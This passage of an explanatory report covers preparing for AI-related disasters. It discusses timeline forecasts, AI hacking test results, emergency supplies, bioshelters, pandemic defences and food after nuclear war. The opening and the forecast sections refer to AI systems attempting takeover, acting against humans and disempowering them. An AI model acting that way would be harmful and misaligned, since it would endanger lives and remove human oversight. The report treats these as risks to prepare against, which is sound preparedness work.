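Preparing could still save lives in the failed takeover attempts that Greenblatt mentions. If many AI systems acted against humans independently, at least one would be more likely to stand to gain from mass deaths, for instance in a pandemic. Measures that couldn't stop AI from winning in the long run could still reduce those deaths. In the worked example, such a failed attempt would be a mass-casualty disaster, and the shelter would protect people from it.

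### What short forecasts favour

A preparation helps only if it is ready before the disaster, and two forecasts from November 2026 suggest there may not be long. One is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, though METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

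The other forecast is from Christiano, who told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. Wells reports that in Toronto, Christiano had called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, points out that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation's board.

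The probabilities in the formula should leave out any disaster that comes before the preparation is ready. If the £30,000 shelter takes a year to build and the risk is the same in each of the five years, a fifth of the risk passes before the shelter is finished, and the benefit falls from £40,000 to £32,000. If half of the risk falls in the first year, the benefit drops to £20,000 and the shelter is no longer worth building. A household that buys its supplies this week keeps almost all of the £1,300 in both cases.

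Some steps are quicker still. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term*, mentions new British advice, dated 2 December 2026, to open a second bank account in case of a cyber shutdown. If opening the account takes an hour that a person values at £20, and the chance of a disruption is 15 percent, the account would need to be worth about £133 during the disruption to justify the time. It could easily be worth that much to a family with no other way to buy food.

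None of these forecasts gives a date for a disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several dates that people tend to confuse, including when AI gains a certain ability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. Preparations therefore have different deadlines. Stored water has to be ready by the time the taps run dry, but laws that protect human influence have to be working while human decisions can still change the outcome, and that period could end while everything still looks normal. Preparations for disempowerment may therefore have the earliest deadline, and they also tend to take the longest.

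Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Someone who leaves a career for a remote cabin because superintelligence might arrive next year will have lost years of that career if it arrives in 2035, whereas someone who bought a few weeks of food can eat it. Short forecasts are therefore a reason to make quick, cheap preparations soon, but a poor reason to make drastic ones.

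### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

A sceptic could object that an estimate made by multiplying made-up probabilities by made-up benefits is itself made up. The forecasters' record gives this objection some support. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for AI that could replace a leading AI company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model at that point gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

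They have also been wrong in the opposite direction. *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the first year ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Most other people underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. All these forecasts are about what AI can do, which people can check within a year or two, whereas nobody has a track record of predicting how many people an AI disaster would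 kill.

So the 5 percent in the worked example deserves very little trust. But a household still has to decide, and buying nothing means acting as though the chance of needing supplies were too low to matter. The household can instead work out how wrong its estimates would have to be to change the decision. The supplies are still worth their price if every disaster is only a quarter as likely as the household thought, because their expected benefit would still be £325, a quarter of £1,300. The shelter stops being worth its price if the chance of a pandemic is below about 1.9 percent, compared with the household's estimate of 2.5 percent. Nobody can distinguish between those two chances, so the calculation supports buying the supplies but doesn't settle whether to buy the shelter.

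A real disagreement between forecasters can also serve as a test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of very rapid AI progress) will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, and Erdil puts it at around 20 percent. Suppose the household took its numbers from someone who puts the chance at 50 percent, and that the risk of every disaster changes in proportion to that chance. Switching to Erdil's estimate would reduce the benefit of the supplies from £1,300 to £520, still well above their cost, and the benefit of the shelter from £40,000 to £16,000, about half its cost. Both men agreed that the gap between them wasn't huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

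Some steps are worth taking across such a wide range of scenarios that the exact probabilities hardly matter. The example understates the value of stored food and water because it leaves out their use in ordinary emergencies. But the benefits are also uncertain, and errors in the estimates multiply. If disasters are half as likely as the household believes and the supplies are half as effective, the benefit falls to £325, barely more than the cost.

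Choosing only steps that help in many scenarios can also leave some scenarios unaddressed. The supplies help in scenarios that account for 20 of the 30 percentage points the household assigns to disaster, but they do nothing about disempowerment, which accounts for 6. A household or government that looked only for cheap, familiar, widely useful purchases would keep finding more supplies to buy. To prepare for disempowerment on the same principle, it would have to look for measures that do some good even if AI never threatens anyone's power, such as courts that can overrule a government agency's automated decisions.

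## What gets a household through weeks without normal services?

A household can do more about a service disruption than about any other AI disaster. Stored water, some cash, a battery radio and spare medicine replace much of what people lose when services stop, and they cost little. AI has become much better at breaking into computer networks, which gives people a new reason to keep these supplies.

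### Could AI cut off power, water or payments?

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they did this without human help. In April, a model had become the first to beat an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in.

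Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

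The test favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. So the test doesn't show that a criminal could use the public version to break into a real company. But safeguards offer little protection once someone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. In tests of models released up to February 2026, AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best ones in hacking ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this didn't predict how soon downloadable models would match later advances.

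The test also included no power station, waterworks or bank. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Electricity substations use different equipment and communication protocols. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, who built a test based on digital substations, point out that most tests of AI hacking cover only ordinary office computing. The British result is therefore much better evidence about whether AI could hack a power company's office systems, such as email, than about whether it could hack the switches in its substations.

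An attack on a company's office computers can still stop its service. In 2021 criminals locked computers on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its pipeline for several days as a precaution. In 2015 attackers got from the office networks of Ukrainian electricity companies into the control systems and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A longer disruption would probably require attackers to damage equipment, hit many companies at once, or keep breaking back in.

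In early November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploiting more weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, which used only weaknesses that were already known (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). In its press release *Cyber chief*, the NCSC predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This prediction is a reason to expect disruptions, but a family can't use it to work out how many days of water to store.

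### How many days does official advice cover?

The British government asks households to prepare for three days. Its Be Ready campaign, launched on 22 October 2026, cites severe weather and doesn't mention AI. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) recommends keeping a small supply of non-perishable food and bottled water. It also recommends joining the Priority Services Register, a free service that helps gas, water and electricity companies identify customers who may need extra support in an emergency.

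France, Ireland and the Netherlands also advise households to prepare for three days. The European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages people across the EU to be self-sufficient for at least 72 hours, and covers cyberattacks and war as well as natural disasters. Sweden asks households to prepare for a week. Its brochure *In case of crisis or war*, which the government sent to every household in late 2024, is mainly about war but also covers cyberattacks and extreme weather. Japan's government, which worries most about earthquakes, recommends at least three days of food and water, and preferably a week. It encourages families to buy slightly more of what they normally eat, use the oldest first and replace what they use.

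These targets are meant to cover the time emergency services need to reach people. They aren't based on an estimate of how long an AI-related disruption would last. A household that wants to cover two weeks has to extend the official lists itself. For food and water, this mostly means multiplying the quantities.

### Payments

Payments can fail in seconds, even when the power is on. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, recently suggested that Britons open a second bank account. Downing Street said this was his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026), so it isn't official advice, unlike Be Ready. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* that Narayan also described British banks as some of the best protected institutions in the world. However, the country's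 financial regulator recorded more cyber incidents in October than in any other month in the previous 18 months.

A second bank account doesn't help if both accounts fail for the same reason. Many banking brands share a licence with a sister brand and run on the same computers, so one fault could lock a customer out of both. Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) relays advice from the British bank LHV to check for a shared licence before opening the second account. LHV also suggests using a different card network for each account, such as Visa for one and Mastercard for the other, and keeping some money in the backup.

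Even unrelated banks depend on some of the same systems. Their customers use the same card terminals in the same shops, and the terminals need electricity and a data connection. The banks may also run the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting banks, airlines and hospitals around the world on the same day. AI could make such failures more common by finding flaws in widely used programs faster than companies can fix them.

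This lowers the value of the account. By the earlier calculation, the account had to be worth about £133 in a disruption to justify the hour spent opening it. If half of all disruptions took down every bank at once, it would have to be worth about £267 in each of the others. It could still be worth opening for someone who keeps their rent and food money in one place.

Cash is useful when card payments fail everywhere. The Dutch central bank suggests keeping €70 at home for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days of essentials. At the same rate, an adult would need about €330 for two weeks, which is more than many people can spare or would want to keep at home. Small notes are best because shops may run out of change. Some shops will close if their tills don't work, so a household still needs stored food.

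Cash and a second account can't replace income for long. Woollacott reports that in late November an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made key online services for pensions and benefits unavailable. If a similar attack stopped the payments themselves, a claimant could soon run out of money in both accounts.

### Phones, water, food and medicine

In a power cut, home broadband and the landlines that run over it stop at once unless the router has a battery. Mobile service usually lasts longer, but the batteries at the masts often run down within a few hours. A battery or wind-up radio can still pick up news. A large power bank will recharge a phone several times, but the phone is only useful while there is a signal, so families should also agree on a place to meet and keep important numbers on paper.

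Taps may run for hours or days before pumps stop and storage tanks empty, but flats on high floors usually lose pressure early. The British government's earlier Prepare website, much of whose advice Be Ready kept, recommends at least 2.5 to 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or 10 litres to include cooking and washing. At 3 litres a day, one person needs 9 litres for three days and 42 litres for two weeks. Clean food-grade containers filled from the tap work as well as shop-bought bottles. If germs contaminate the supply, keeping the water at a rolling boil for a minute makes it safe to drink, but doesn't remove chemicals.

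A closed fridge keeps food safe for about four hours without power, and a full freezer for about two days, according to the US Department of Agriculture, so it makes sense to eat the fridge food first, then the frozen food, then the tins. At 2,000 calories a day, two weeks of food is 28,000 calories per person. Most of it should be edible cold, because an electric cooker won't work and a camping stove can fill a room with carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell.

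Medicine often runs out later than other supplies, but the consequences can be worse. Pharmacies depend on frequent deliveries, electronic prescriptions and working computers. People who take a daily medicine can keep a week or two in reserve by requesting each repeat prescription as soon as the rules allow. Most insulin lasts about four weeks at normal room temperature once in use, but the leaflet gives the limit for each product. People who use an oxygen concentrator or ventilator at home need a plan with their supplier for power cuts, because a household power bank won't run most of these machines for long.

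The table gives amounts for one person. The prices are rough estimates for Britain, and the equipment is for the whole household.

| What fails | Three days | Two weeks | Cost of two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | about £60 in cash; second account | more cash if affordable | none, apart from the risk of theft |
| Communications and light | radio, power bank, torches, batteries, paper list of numbers | the same, with more batteries | £40–£70 per household |
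| Water | 9 litres | 42 litres | £10–£15 if bottled |
| Refrigeration | 6,000 calories of food that keeps | 28,000 calories | £30–£55 |
| Medicine | three days' reserve | two weeks' reserve; first-aid kit | £5–£10 per household for the kit |
| Heating | blankets, warm clothes, carbon monoxide alarm | the same | £15–£20 per household for the alarm |

For a household of four, this comes to roughly £220 to £380, much less than the £1,200 (£300 a person) assumed in the worked example. The true cost is even lower if the family eats the food before it expires.

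Many households have less than this. In the 2023 National Household Survey by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), about half of adults considered themselves prepared for a disaster, but someone can feel prepared without having any stored water.

Some people can't afford to keep even £55 of food in reserve. The Cabinet Office consulted charities that work with foodbank users and people in insecure housing, and many of the steps it recommends are free. It also argues that if those who can prepare do so, emergency services can concentrate on those most in need. This is reasonable, especially if better-off households buy in advance instead of emptying the shelves on the first day. But it works only if the emergency services have supplies to hand out and can find the people who need them. Refilling bottles, joining the Priority Services Register and making an arrangement with a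 neighbour cost almost nothing. For anything more, poorer households depend on stocks that a council, charity or government holds for them.

### Backups, accounts and callers

A disruption can destroy records as well as interrupt services. Many people keep their photos and documents on a laptop that copies every change to online storage. If malicious software scrambles the files on the laptop, it may scramble the online copies too, which is another correlated failure. A copy on an external drive avoids this if the owner unplugs the drive after each backup. Paper copies of prescriptions, insurance details and a recent bank statement are useful when nothing electronic works.

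The NCSC found that attackers were using known weaknesses, which makes software updates more worthwhile. Its evidence is about organisations, but updates fix known flaws in home computers too. A password manager lets people use a different password for every account, so that one stolen password doesn't open all of them. The email account needs the most protection because anyone who controls it can reset the passwords for the others. A second login step, such as a code from an app, also helps, but it can lock the owner out if the phone breaks. Most services provide backup codes that people can print and keep somewhere safe.

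Criminals take advantage of confusion, and AI can now imitate a relative's voice from a short recording. In 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word to ask suspicious callers for. Someone under pressure may forget to ask or give the word away, so it's safer to hang up and call back on a number already on the paper list. If a caller claims to be from a bank, customers of most large British banks can hang up and dial 159 to reach their bank. None of this works if the phones are down, so a family should also decide in advance that nobody sends money or hands over a password because of a message they can't check.

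### Do household supplies reduce harm?

Heagele (2016), in *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits*, found little research on whether people who own emergency kits fare better after a disaster. With so little direct evidence, the best alternative is to look at what harmed people in real outages and ask whether supplies at home would have helped.

On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power just after midday. Most customers had it back by the next morning, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Card payments and mobile networks failed in many places, so people with cash and battery radios were better off. But three members of one family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator, which shows that misusing emergency equipment can be worse than not having it.

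Short blackouts can cause more deaths than officials notice at the time. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths than expected during the August 2003 blackout, which lasted a day or two. Stored food would have prevented few of these deaths, since most were from disease rather than accidents and the blackout was too short for anyone to starve.

In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to more than four million Texan homes and businesses, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths related to the storm. About two-thirds were from exposure to cold, 19 were from carbon monoxide and about 25 were from existing illnesses that got worse. Warm bedding, a carbon monoxide alarm or a neighbour with a working fireplace could have prevented some of these deaths. Stored water and tinned food would have made little difference to the death toll,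 although bottled water would have helped the millions of people who had to boil their tap water.

Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in September 2017 is a closer example of weeks-long disruption. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households. By the end of the year, they had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without running water and 41 without mobile coverage. The study estimated about 4,600 excess deaths, with a very wide range of roughly 800 to 8,500, and attributed about a third to delayed or interrupted medical care. Some people couldn't get their medicines or had no power for their breathing equipment. The hurricane also wrecked roads and power lines, which a cyberattack would mostly leave standing, so Maria's effects are probably near the bad end of what an attack could cause.

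These figures provide a check on the worked example's estimate that supplies bring a benefit of £300 a person in a service disruption. The Texan storm killed about one person in 120,000. Even if supplies had prevented half of those deaths, the benefit would be only a little over £1 a person, with the example's other numbers unchanged. In Puerto Rico, about one person in 700 died, by the central estimate, and preventing half of those deaths would be worth about £210 a person. Preventing half is a generous assumption, because household supplies can't replace hospital care.

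For a disruption of a few days, comfort is a better reason than survival to buy supplies. If food and water cost £30 a person, not counting what the household would eat anyway, and the chance of needing them is 15 percent, they are worth buying if having them during a disruption is worth at least £200 a person. Many people would pay that to avoid queuing for water with small children, though someone living alone near a relative with a well might not.

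Two weeks of supplies would have covered only a sixth of the average time Puerto Rican households went without power. Storing months of food is more relevant to a pandemic or famine. The deaths in Texas and Puerto Rico suggest that an ordinary household preparing for a disruption should get blankets, a carbon monoxide alarm and a reserve of medicine before a third week of tinned food.

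## Can shelters and stockpiles keep people alive through a pandemic, war or famine?

A pandemic or a famine after a large war can last for years, so two weeks of supplies would run out before the danger passed. The right preparations also depend on the hazard. A plastic tent full of clean air keeps out germs but not radiation from fallout, and three years of rice doesn't help someone who is already infected.

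### How a bioshelter works

A *bioshelter* is a room or tent that a fan fills with filtered air, at slightly higher pressure than the air outside. Air flows out through every small gap, so germs can't drift in. Microchip factories protect their cleanrooms in the same way. Ulrik Horn's *Last Line of Defense* describes an inflatable plastic bubble that stands inside a garage, barn or large living room. Horn has started a company to make these shelters, so he has a financial interest in them, but he also writes that most effort should go into preventing the disaster he designs for.

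The air inside reaches a steady state when as many germs leave each hour as enter. At that point, the concentration of germs indoors, as a share of the concentration outdoors, is

(filtered flow × filter leakage + unfiltered inflow) ÷ total flow

Filter leakage is the fraction of germs that gets through the filter, and unfiltered inflow is air that enters any other way. Suppose the fan pushes 200 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter that stops 99.97 percent of particles. With no unfiltered inflow, the share of germs in the incoming air that gets inside is 200 × 0.0003 ÷ 200, or about 1/3,300. If another 2 cubic metres an hour enter unfiltered, the share rises to (0.06 + 2) ÷ 202, or about 1/98. The unfiltered air brings in about 33 times as many germs as get through the filter.

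| Filters | Unfiltered inflow | Indoor share of outdoor germs | A year inside is like being outdoors for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | 1/3,300 | 2.6 hours |
| One | 2 m³/h | 1/98 | 3.7 days |
| Four in a row | 2 m³/h | 1/101 | 3.6 days |
| Four in a row | none | about 1 in 100 trillion | far less than a second |

Better filters hardly help a shelter that leaks. Wind is a likely cause of leaks, because in most places gusts sometimes press on a wall harder than the fan presses from inside. Horn puts the bubble inside a building for this reason.

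Few households would need such a tent against an ordinary respiratory virus. People mostly catch flu or Covid from someone in the same room, and outdoor air dilutes the virus quickly. A family that could stay at home and let nobody in would get most of the protection without one. A bioshelter adds more in a block of flats where air moves between homes, or against a germ that survives and multiplies outdoors.

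Horn designs for a germ that multiplies outdoors, such as *mirror bacteria*, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life. Nobody has made them, but in late 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise them and that they could spread through the environment with few natural enemies. AI could make their creation more likely by speeding up biological research, though Horn's argument doesn't depend on AI.

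He starts from the highest recorded concentration of microbes he could find, about 10 million per cubic metre of air in a dust storm. He assumes that a single mirror bacterium could kill everyone in the shelter. Four people would take in up to about 100,000 cubic metres of air in a year, carrying roughly a trillion bacteria. To keep the chance of any getting through below 1 percent, the filters must stop all but one in 100 trillion.

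No single filter does that, so Horn puts several in a row. Plants that handled plutonium during the Cold War did the same. In tests at Los Alamos, about one particle in a trillion got through on average, and one in 10 billion at worst. By Horn's numbers, filters like those would let in about one bacterium a year, or a hundred at worst. He is fairly certain that engineers can do a hundred times better than the Los Alamos average, but he cites no test that achieved this.

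### What a bioshelter costs and how it could fail

Horn expected to sell his first version, which holds up to four people, for $39,000. About $20,200 of that is parts: $10,300 for the bubble, $3,900 for filters and ducts, $4,000 for sterilising water and $2,000 for waste. Electricity, food and furniture are extra. He estimated that materials for a plainer tent for six people would cost $46,400, or $7,733 each, including solar power for a sunny climate, a year of food, a protective suit and decontamination equipment. He made these estimates before he had built a unit. Rob Price has reported in Business Insider on a home-built bioshelter that cost less than $10,000. A careful amateur could plausibly fit one good filter and stop most leaks, but would need to measure particles inside and out to know whether the level inside was closer to 1/3,300 or 1/98 of the level outside.

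Horn considers the door perhaps the most vulnerable part of a shelter. The only thorough, tested decontamination method he found uses hydrogen peroxide vapour and is meant for moving germ-free laboratory animals between cages. The best protective suit he found lets through about one particle in 50,000. In the dust-storm air he designs for, someone wearing it would still breathe in a few hundred bacteria an hour.

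A power cut would also be dangerous, because without its fan the shelter loses pressure and fresh air. Four resting adults breathe out roughly 80 litres of carbon dioxide an hour, enough to raise the level in a sealed 40-cubic-metre tent by about 0.2 percentage points. They would probably have headaches within a day and would soon have to let in outside air. Horn allows about $12,000 for solar panels, batteries and related equipment on Spain's Mediterranean coast. A cloudier or colder place would need more. The cheapest plan is to rely on the grid and hope that the government protects the workers who run it.

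Up to 50 litres of waste a day must leave the shelter without letting anything back in, including air bubbles or bacteria growing along the pipe. Filters clean only the air that comes from outside, so someone who caught a virus the day before moving in could infect everyone else. The occupants could also have to open the door within the first month if someone's appendix burst or medication ran out.

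Nobody knows how well a family would cope with a year in a tent. Horn considers the Covid lockdowns quite benign in comparison. A mirror-bacteria disaster might never end, so he sees shelters as a way to keep people alive while others find a way to live outside. A reader of his essay objected that mirror bacteria would mainly threaten the food supply by changing ecosystems, which no tent protects against. The reader also thought some existing antibiotics would still treat an infection.

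Horn makes a different case for governments than for households. He thinks a few hundred occupied shelters might save humanity from extinction, if outdoor conditions improved after some months. More shelters would then add little until there were enough to keep alive the engineers, nurses and farmers that a working society needs.

### Masks, clean air and early warning

Horn says shelters are the wrong response to the other two kinds of pandemic that could threaten civilisation, which the biologist Kevin Esvelt calls "wildfire" and "stealth" pandemics. Wildfire pandemics spread very fast, and Horn would rely mainly on protective equipment such as masks to counter them. Stealth pandemics spread widely before anyone has symptoms, so he would rely on early detection, because people won't move into a shelter to escape a disease they don't know about.

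A reusable rubber respirator costs perhaps $50, so the price of one $39,000 shelter would buy about 780. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitting half-face respirator cuts the contaminants the wearer breathes in to a tenth, and a full-face one to a fiftieth. That is much less protection than a good shelter gives, but the wearer can drive an ambulance or repair the power lines that families in shelters also depend on for electricity.

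Masks have to be stockpiled before a pandemic, because every country wants them at the same time once it starts. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, which filter out at least 95 percent of particles, while officials thought a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks. Fewer reusable respirators would be needed, since one can last a worker for months with spare filters.

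Masks and filters also work against unidentified germs. This matters because someone could use AI to design a germ that gets around a particular vaccine or test. In an interview that Huie quotes, Esvelt recommends assuming that the attacker is smarter, has more resources and has studied the defences. Esvelt therefore prefers physical barriers, such as protective gear that uses air pressure to keep microbes away from the wearer's face. Making a germ that passes through a filter and still infects people is much harder than changing its surface proteins with a computer.

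Cleaner indoor air protects people who aren't wearing masks. In *The Environmental Control of Epidemic Contagion*, Wells, Wells and Wilder (1942) reported on Philadelphia schools that fitted ultraviolet lamps to disinfect the air. During a measles epidemic, about 13 percent of the susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 percent in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere found much smaller effects, probably because the children also mixed on buses and in other places without lamps. So cleaning the air in a few buildings does much less than cleaning it nearly everywhere people meet.

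Engineers are now trying to automate such systems. Zimmer and Gutman (2026) describe a team that hopes to build a sensor that could recognise up to 100 pathogens. If the risk of infection rose, software might turn on ultraviolet lamps in a hospital's ventilation and alert staff to put on extra protection. But each of the sensor's molecular hooks catches a specific stretch of genetic material, so a newly designed germ might not trigger any of them. To detect such a germ, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage and look for anything new that is becoming more common.

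Early warning is valuable because infections multiply. Asimov Press' *Keeping Ahead of Contagion* gives the example of a disease in which each person infects two others, so one case leads to 64 within 30 days. The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea spread for months before anyone recognised it. It had reached neighbouring countries by the time officials confirmed it, and it eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

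The same arithmetic shows why vaccines can't be the only plan. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, wants to cut that gap to 100 days. But if cases double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which turns one case into about a million. If masks and clean air halved the spread, each infected person would infect only one other, and the number of new cases would stay level until the vaccine arrived.

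In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the most hopeful estimate of what these measures could do together. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people quickly that they are infected could cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system in the nose and lungs could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Combined, he estimates, they could cut transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles.

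That is true only near the top of his range. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Multiplying his three factors gives an 18-fold cut, which would bring that number to one or less. A tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the epidemic would continue. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone takes part and that the measures don't overlap, but someone already isolating at home gains less from clean air at the office. Still, a threefold cut would stop a disease as contagious as the early strains of Covid.

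Any of this equipment can decay between emergencies. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) recommends that American agencies regularly rehearse their response, from spotting a germ's genetic sequence to delivering a treatment, through live exercises as well as tabletop discussions. It also calls for long-term public funding, because companies are unlikely to maintain production lines they might rarely use.

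### War, and the harvests after it

A nuclear war would require a shelter with thick walls, but people would need it for much less time than in a pandemic. The radiation from fallout drops to about a tenth with every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. A basement or the middle of a large concrete building blocks much of the radiation, while a plastic bioshelter blocks almost none. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population, mostly under homes and public buildings.

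For people far from the explosions, famine would be the greater danger, because soot from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years. A family could store enough food to live through three years without a harvest, though the amount would be large. At 2,100 calories a day, one person would need about 2.3 million calories over that time. Dry staples such as rice, wheat, oats and beans contain about 3,500 calories a kilogram, so each person would need roughly 650 kg.

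A family of four would have to store 2.6 tonnes of rice, or 650 kg each. Each person's share takes up slightly more space than a tall fridge-freezer and costs roughly £650 to £1,000 in bulk. White rice keeps for decades in sealed containers without oxygen. The family would also need fat, vitamin C to prevent scurvy, and fuel and clean water for cooking, and would have to decide what to do when hungry neighbours asked for food.

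Storage on this scale can't work for everyone. The world's population would need about 5.3 billion tonnes, which is nearly two years of the world's cereal harvest. Cereal stocks are a little under 900 million tonnes. They would last about six months if countries shared them evenly and used none for animal feed or fuel. Most research has therefore looked at how to keep producing food after the disaster.

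Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, simulated maize at 38,572 locations under six sizes of nuclear war. Five million tonnes of soot, roughly what a small regional war might produce, cut world maize production by 7 percent. The 150 million tonnes from a full war between the United States and Russia cut it by 80 percent. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light and could bring the loss to 87 percent. Switching to varieties that mature quickly in the cold raised production by about 10 percent compared with not adapting, but only if farmers had the seeds. They suggest that countries store these seeds in advance. Full recovery took 7 to 12 years, much longer than the three years of rice.

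An earlier study, *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia and colleagues, 2022), also estimated deaths. It combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and found that more than 5 billion people could starve after the largest war. That figure assumes that trade stops and people adapt only a little. It also assumes a given amount of soot, and scientists disagree about how much there would be. *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), a Los Alamos study, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Other climate scientists replied that the simulation included too little fuel.

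The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit research group, studies how people could avoid this famine. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled the whole food system after the 150-million-tonne war. They concluded that, if countries kept trading, the world could greatly reduce starvation by eating crops that now go to animals and fuel, moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, and producing new foods.

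One of those foods is seaweed. Jehn and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, used a growth model to estimate that farms in tropical seas could produce energy equal to 45 percent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months. Seaweed would grow faster after a worse war, because colder surface water mixes with deeper water and brings up nutrients. But it contains so much iodine that it could safely make up only about 15 percent of what people eat, and the rest would have to be used for animal feed or fuel. The farms would also need enormous amounts of rope and many working boats within months of a nuclear war. ALLFED's results show that feeding people would be physically possible, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would cooperate well enough to do it.

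A cyberattack that damaged electricity grids around the world could cause famine without a nuclear winter, by stopping the supply of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) used a statistical model of four major crops to estimate that yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and by 35 to 48 percent once those ran out. Losses could reach 75 percent in parts of Europe and the Americas, but would be smaller in most African countries, where farmers use fewer of these supplies. Of the food studies, this is the most relevant to an AI disaster short of nuclear war. It suggests that the world could still grow enough calories for everyone if people ate most of the crops directly, although trucks and ships would also need fuel to deliver them.

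### Islands that could feed themselves

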